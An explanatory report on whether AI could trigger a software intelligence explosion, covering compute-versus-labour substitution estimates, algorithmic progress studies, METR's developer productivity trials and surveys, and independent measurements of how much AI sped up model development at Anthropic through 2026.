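*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* asks how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on improving it. One argument against an explosion is that the AIs would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Suppose a company's chips can run 200 experiments at once and each takes a day. A million researchers could propose new ideas every hour, but the company could test only 200 a day. The automated researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

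Both sides accept that chips are scarce. They disagree about how much of the shortage can be offset by better thinking, such as choosing more informative experiments or stopping unpromising ones early.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when more of one input can easily make up for a shortage of another. If σ stays constant, research output is:

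Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is research labour, K is experiment compute and a is the weight on labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1−a), the form of Greenblatt's rule of thumb. The table below uses that rule's weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Both inputs start at 1, then labour rises to 100 while compute stays fixed.

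| σ | Calculation | Output | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.55 × 100^0.5 + 0.45)^2 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 100^0.55 | 12.6 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1 / (0.55/100 + 0.45) | 2.2 | 2.22 |

If σ is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research output only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour brings output close to that ceiling.

The maximum speed-up depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with equal weights on labour and compute, research could go at most twice as fast if σ is 0.5, about 6 times as fast if it is 0.71, and 32 times as fast if it is 0.83. Epoch AI had used a value of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that an intelligence explosion would soon end.

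*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, it is enough for the returns to research, r, to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If improvements did get easier to find in this way, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

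### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and these companies bought far more of it per researcher, as expected if they could easily replace labour with compute. The estimate was 2.58, which means halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much of it per researcher.

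Their second version counts near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to a company's largest training runs, instead of raw computing power. The largest runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as would be expected if researchers could not do without such experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

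The two versions rest on different assumptions about how large a model a useful experiment needs. Testing an idea gets cheaper every year if researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed size, but more expensive if they need one 1% as large as the latest model.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

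The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, the theoretical threshold under which output has a ceiling. With the weights in the table, the ceiling at 0.89 would be nearly 800 times the starting output. A value slightly below 1 would therefore hardly restrain the early stages of an explosion, though a value near zero would prevent one.

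### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says a key question is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied this by trying to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which had judged one kind of scale-dependent progress to be negligible, the kind in which efficiency improves faster as models grow.

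Gundlach and colleagues first trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the standard language network before the transformer. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team had not tested brought the total gain to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

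They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute typically used to train a notable model in 2023, they estimated that even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text added a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for about 10 of the 12 doublings in efficiency that they could reconstruct, or 88%.

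Small experiments can mislead, as the history of that rule shows. An earlier rule, from 2020, recommended too little training text, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. An algorithm could also perform worse than its rival on a small model but better on a large one, and an automated researcher limited to small tests would then discard it.

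Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million parameters, so their main result is a long extrapolation from small experiments. They also did not test improvements in data or any improvements made after 2023, including the expansion of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress.

If the result holds, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from using the transformer in ever larger training runs, not from a steady series of discoveries. A forecast that extends the old trend but holds the number of chips fixed would then be too optimistic.

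But a fixed stock of chips would not rule out large gains. At a 2023 computing budget, replacing an LSTM with a transformer would have saved more than 99% of the computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that the gain from better algorithms can be larger when the fixed computing budget is larger. A software intelligence explosion would begin with an enormous stock of chips, so it could benefit from algorithms that are useless on a small one, though researchers would still have to find them.

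*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pessimistic case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100 unless T also rises.

They offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they had reason to look for algorithms that would suit it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different improvements and find them.

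### Weak links

Experiment compute is what economists call a weak link, an essential part of a process that holds back the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so even unlimited output of every other task cannot make up for a shortage of the scarcest one. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

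In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, the American economy is still growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

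Using the same model, Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of private-sector productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving at their existing tasks but never taken on new ones. By analogy, AI that already writes code would speed up research more by learning to choose experiments than by writing code faster. The calculation is rough because they used ChatGPT to identify newly automated tasks. Their forecasts also cover an economy with a lot of physical work, so they are little guide to how soon AI could take over research.

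Better AI can take over human work that slows research, but it cannot replace chips in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the replacement of human labour and explicitly leaves limits on experiment compute for later work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that fast enough automation could overcome hard-to-automate tasks, but describes the evidence on compute as mixed.

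### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's main reply is that borrowed estimates of σ are a poor guide to AI research, for much the same reasons that Ho and Whitfill doubted the growth equation. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median estimate was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its average. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise around whichever input is plentiful.

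Forethought concludes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. Its formula gives a larger effect. With labour and compute weighted equally, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. With a 100,000-fold increase, the figures are 316 and 20. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining one as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

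A second reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If they double the efficiency of training, they can test twice as many models of a given ability. This does not help if each test has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, because the largest run benefits from the new software too. Forethought answers that progress did not slow over the previous decade, even though the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips and so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this answer, because some of that progress may have come from the larger runs.

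More efficient code also helps, but some parts of the code can be improved only a little. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that improving a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. They expect AI to produce spurts of progress on the parts of training that are easy to test, followed by slowdowns as other parts become the limit.

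*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on the choice of experiments. It tested models and human experts on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data. The model or expert proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI wrote and ran all the code. Each had one chip and up to 40 hours of computing time per problem. A model that needed 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 had a compute multiplier of 2.

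Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a whole company, it would raise output substantially even where labour is a poor substitute for compute. In the worked case with σ at 0.5, making compute 2.3 times as effective raises output from 2.2 to about 5.0.

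Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking could replace extra computation. They made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for results. It began to predict scores and to set conditions for stopping an experiment early. It needed about 28% less computing time to reach the same result, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results, which could let researchers skip some experiments. On 1,173 past experiments, the best model had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the limit set by random variation.

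The problems were much easier to test than most frontier research. Each came with a fast, reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the models' multipliers fell by about half. Tests on a single chip also cannot show whether an idea will work in a training run that uses thousands. The models mostly combined or adapted known methods. None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, though none of the human experts' did either.

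Claude Opus 4.8 chose experiments about as well when another copy wrote the code as when it did both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the work split and 0.80 as a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. The single agent cost about half as much.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents repeated eight research projects on faster chips. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experiment design was holding the agents back. This may not apply to better agents, which could make good use of the extra computing power and then run short of it.

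### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI must help research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They assumed that software efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, and estimated that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. Those 6.5 points would have to raise research effort at least 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

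Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly the same period Anthropic's staff went from getting little clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

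The comparison is sensitive to two inputs. They assumed that software efficiency triples each year, but they cite one estimate of a tenfold yearly increase. Using that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain. The fourfold figure, however, applies only to labour. If labour makes up a third of research spending and σ is 1, the gain in total research effort is about 3% per point. With both changes, the gain is still below the threshold.

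Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better-chosen experiments, which in their tests makes compute about 15% more effective per ECI point. If AI did all the research, this gain would make the loop self-sustaining across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of research spending, the loop would fall short whenever experiments took more than about 30% of it. Experiments probably exceed that share now, since Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

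### Signs that compute is the limit

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers should depend strongly on σ. In the worked example, after labour has risen a hundredfold, doubling it again adds 46% to output if σ is 1 but less than 1% if σ is 0.5. Doubling compute instead adds 37% if σ is 1 and 98% if σ is 0.5. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment with random computing budgets would be more reliable, and it would cost less to run with AI teams than with human ones.

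If computing power for experiments were the main limit on research, a company should stop adding automated researchers and use the chips for experiments instead. OpenAI did the opposite in the first half of 2026, when the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold. This suggests that AI labour was still worth more than the experiments it displaced, although the share may have started very small.

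Compute would also look like the limit if ideas that worked in small tests increasingly failed in full-scale training, or if software progress slowed soon after a company's supply of chips stopped growing. The strongest evidence against a compute limit would be software that kept improving rapidly on a fixed supply of chips. No leading company has held its supply constant for long enough to test this, so METR looked for less direct signs of a bottleneck at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

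## July 2025 to July 2026: measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

Cunningham and colleagues based part of their estimate on how productive Anthropic's staff felt, because they had little better evidence. The most direct way to check such a feeling is to compare similar work done with and without AI. METR did this with experienced programmers in the first half of 2025 and found that the programmers were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

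### METR's randomised trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, which are programs whose code anyone can read and modify. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through the same steps:

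1. The developer chose a real piece of work that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long it would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI for it.
3. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If not, the developer had to work without generative AI.
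4. The developer finished the work, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem in earlier field studies, which had found gains of 14% to 51% by counting things like lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise these counts without getting more done, for example by writing longer code for the same function.

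The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they could not tell whether AI was helping. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

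Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the AI was unreliable, the projects were large and complicated, the developers already knew the projects very well, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of how each project worked, and the developers were too optimistic about when AI would help.

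Several of these conditions are less common in AI research. Someone testing a new training method often writes a short program, runs it a few times and throws it away. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects. The 19% slowdown was therefore never a good estimate for AI companies, and it applies to models that are now out of date. The gap between how much developers believed AI helped them and its measured effect is more important for later evidence, because most of it comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

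### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time tasks took returning developers by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For new developers the saving was 4%, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown, so both intervals include zero effect.

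METR considered both figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving even a few such tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5% on eight of them and 80% on the other two, an average saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 5%.

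Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of his or her no-AI tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

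METR thought the estimates were probably too low, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described the speed-up from newer models as material. The trial gave only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. METR's method also becomes harder to use as AI improves, because people who benefit more from AI are less willing to join a trial that might take it away. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop developers from picking their tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

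### What technical workers reported

METR next surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI let them work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were that AI raised it by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question.

An example from METR shows how the measured speedup can be so much larger than the gain in value. Suppose someone starts spending a tenth of the week using AI to build websites that would take 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of their work. Without AI, that week's work would take 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks. The person is 3.9 times as fast by this measure, but the websites may be worth very little.

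Answers to two of the value questions were also considerably less consistent with each other than METR expected. One question asked how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the other asked what fraction of its value the respondent could have produced without AI. Someone who says that a month's work would have taken two months without AI should answer "half" to the second question.

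There are several reasons to think the answers were too high:

- In the 2025 trial, developers had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.
- METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected for the trial's findings, though they may also have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less well.
- Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.
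- Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

The trend in respondents' estimates may be more informative than their level. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If people exaggerated both figures by the same proportion, the benefit still rose by about half in a year. But this comparison depends on their memory of 2025, when developers in METR's study thought AI made them faster even though it slowed them down.

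### Anthropic's internal figures

Anthropic published much more specific numbers in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Its eightfold rise began in 2025 and sped up in 2026 as models became able to work alone for longer.

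In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have reduced how much extra, low-value work inflated the estimate. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings.

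Some of the new output would not have existed without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. Measured by speed, the gain is enormous, but nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so the work was probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

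Anthropic also tested how well Claude did parts of the research. In one standard exercise, a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warned against reading the result as a speed-up in real training.

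Claude did less well at choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview could therefore often correct a mistake, but would have been a poor replacement for a researcher who was already choosing well.

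As Amdahl's law predicts, the faster coding had already created a new bottleneck, because people could not review the code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Anthropic responded by having Claude review every change too.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In July 2026, Kwa calculated a researcher uplift of about 2.83 using the formula 8^s, where s is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa set s at one half, a rough guess based on asking people what seemed reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

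How easily code substitutes for other work matters much less. Kwa checked this using the constant-elasticity formula, with code and other work as the two inputs. Each row below is consistent with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity, σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

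Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more thinking, so they spend less of their time coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made them extremely fast at coding, which would also have freed many hours for other work. When σ is high, they spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the same output.

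This stability is partly a coincidence, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and 8 happens to be close to that. If code output had risen thirtyfold, the same formula would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 7.0 at σ = 1.5. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The eightfold rise also rules out the extreme view that code is useful only in a fixed proportion to other work. If that were true, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most have doubled their output of both, even if coding had become instantaneous.

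### Code that is longer or less useful

These estimates count a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written before AI. That is doubtful because AI helps most with routine code, which usually matters less. When Kwa assumed a much smaller speed-up for important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle value, 1.83, lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to around 2. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters. Models would have had to become much wordier in six months to account for that, and Kwa saw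 no sign that they had.

Code can also be concise and work perfectly but have little value. METR staff, for example, used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. Researchers may write a lot of such code because it is fun. If they do, the time they spend coding is no longer a good guide to how much the code contributes.

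Nate Rush, one of the leaders of the 2025 trial, thought these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase amounts to roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the uplift is only about 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing such a firm conclusion from a single measure. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps with more than code. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

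Kwa and Rush disagree less about the pace of AI progress than about how much AI speeds up researchers. Under Greenblatt's rule, with computing power held fixed, Kwa's figure of 2.83 implies that progress is about 1.77 times as fast, and Rush's assumptions imply about 1.3 times. Progress could also speed up without help from AI. Kwa notes that computing power was tripling every year, which by the same rule multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 a year.

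### Anthropic's estimate and METR's criticism

Anthropic had its own reason to ask whether the pace of AI progress had doubled. Under its safety policy, AI has reached a critical level of research ability if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the company's research. The company surveyed 16 technical staff and reported that none thought the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic also thought, with little confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady exponential rate over the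 previous year.

By April, when Anthropic described Mythos Preview, the evidence was harder to interpret. The company had begun tracking its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (the AECI). Their scores had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison began. Anthropic nevertheless judged, in a line that Kwa quotes, that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a doubling of its pace of progress.

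Anthropic gave several reasons. Staff who had worked on the main advances said they had made them without much help from AI, though the company kept the details secret. The models that helped build Mythos Preview were also weaker than it, so the trend did not yet reflect what the new model would contribute. The major discoveries credited to Mythos Preview in early reports had turned out to be smaller when checked, and in some cases it had only carried out a plan that a person had specified.

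Anthropic's last reason was that a large gain in productivity produces a much smaller gain in progress. Technical staff reported an average productivity uplift of about 4, but the company estimated that progress would double only if the uplift were roughly ten times larger. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, an uplift of 4 already makes progress 2.1 times as fast. If doubling progress requires an uplift of 40, the weight is only about 0.19, and an uplift of 4 makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic did not publish the calculation, so outsiders could not check the assumption that its conclusion depended on most.

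In May 2026, METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, its assessment of the February report. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview. METR agreed that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

Much of the criticism was about the staff survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 49% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher gave the same answer as someone who saw almost none. In the questionnaire, Anthropic told employees that the survey would help to rule a dangerous level of ability in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted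 only those five to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, so METR objected to Anthropic counting that person as a no.

METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress might become much faster even though the survey's answer would still be no. Anthropic's April statement addressed this possibility more directly by estimating the effect on the pace of progress.

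METR accepted the February conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions. For future reports, METR recommended larger and more neutral surveys, and suggested measuring research more directly by tracking how quickly algorithms became more efficient and how much Anthropic spent on each input to research.

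## Autumn 2026: measuring faster progress at whole companies

Surveys and counts of code measure how much AI helps researchers. To find out whether the models themselves are improving faster, one can plot capability scores over time and look for a change in slope. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with public data, and METR did it in the autumn with Anthropic's internal data.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

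Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures. The first is the ECI, with data going back to March 2022. The second is METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. The third is an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth is an index it built from WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools.

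Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant pace, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better even if it predicts the future badly, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and checked it against the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

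Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had brought a one-off jump in ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

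The acceleration came with the first reasoning models in 2024, when developers were expanding reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. AI was doing little research at the time, so the acceleration had a cause other than automated research. Epoch AI also could not tell whether progress would go on accelerating. A pair of straight lines, which implies a single change of pace, predicted the data well, but so did several upward-bending curves, including a hyperbola, which implies that each gain takes less time than the last.

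### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To look for a more recent change, METR needed data from inside a company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

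The data included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees gained access. METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not try the models itself.

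Because staff use new models before the public does, a study of public releases alone might miss the latest part of any acceleration.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and can be graded by a program or a language model. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed.

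The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year.

Other recent estimates had been lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer internal models.

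### How much the figure depends on the analysis

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or scale. A benchmark shows that one question is harder than another, but the distance between them on a common scale depends partly on a statistical assumption about how difficulty is distributed. If the assumption spreads the hardest questions further apart, recent models appear to have gained more. With different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

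Although the estimates spanned that range, nearly all of METR's alternative analyses gave a figure close to two, according to Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The analyses included different statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks and models.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, it suggests that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own record the better baseline. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

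The philosopher Toby Ord reached the same figure of 1.4 in a different way. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 the next. If the larger run accounts for 5 of those points, the remaining 14 are only 1.4 times the old rate.

On Ord's reading, Mythos was a one-off jump, so progress after it should have fallen back to a pace only moderately faster than the old one. But when METR added the newest internal models, the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9, which made a lasting change of pace look more plausible. This counts against Ord's reading but does not refute it, because there were only a few new models and some might also have come from unusually large runs.

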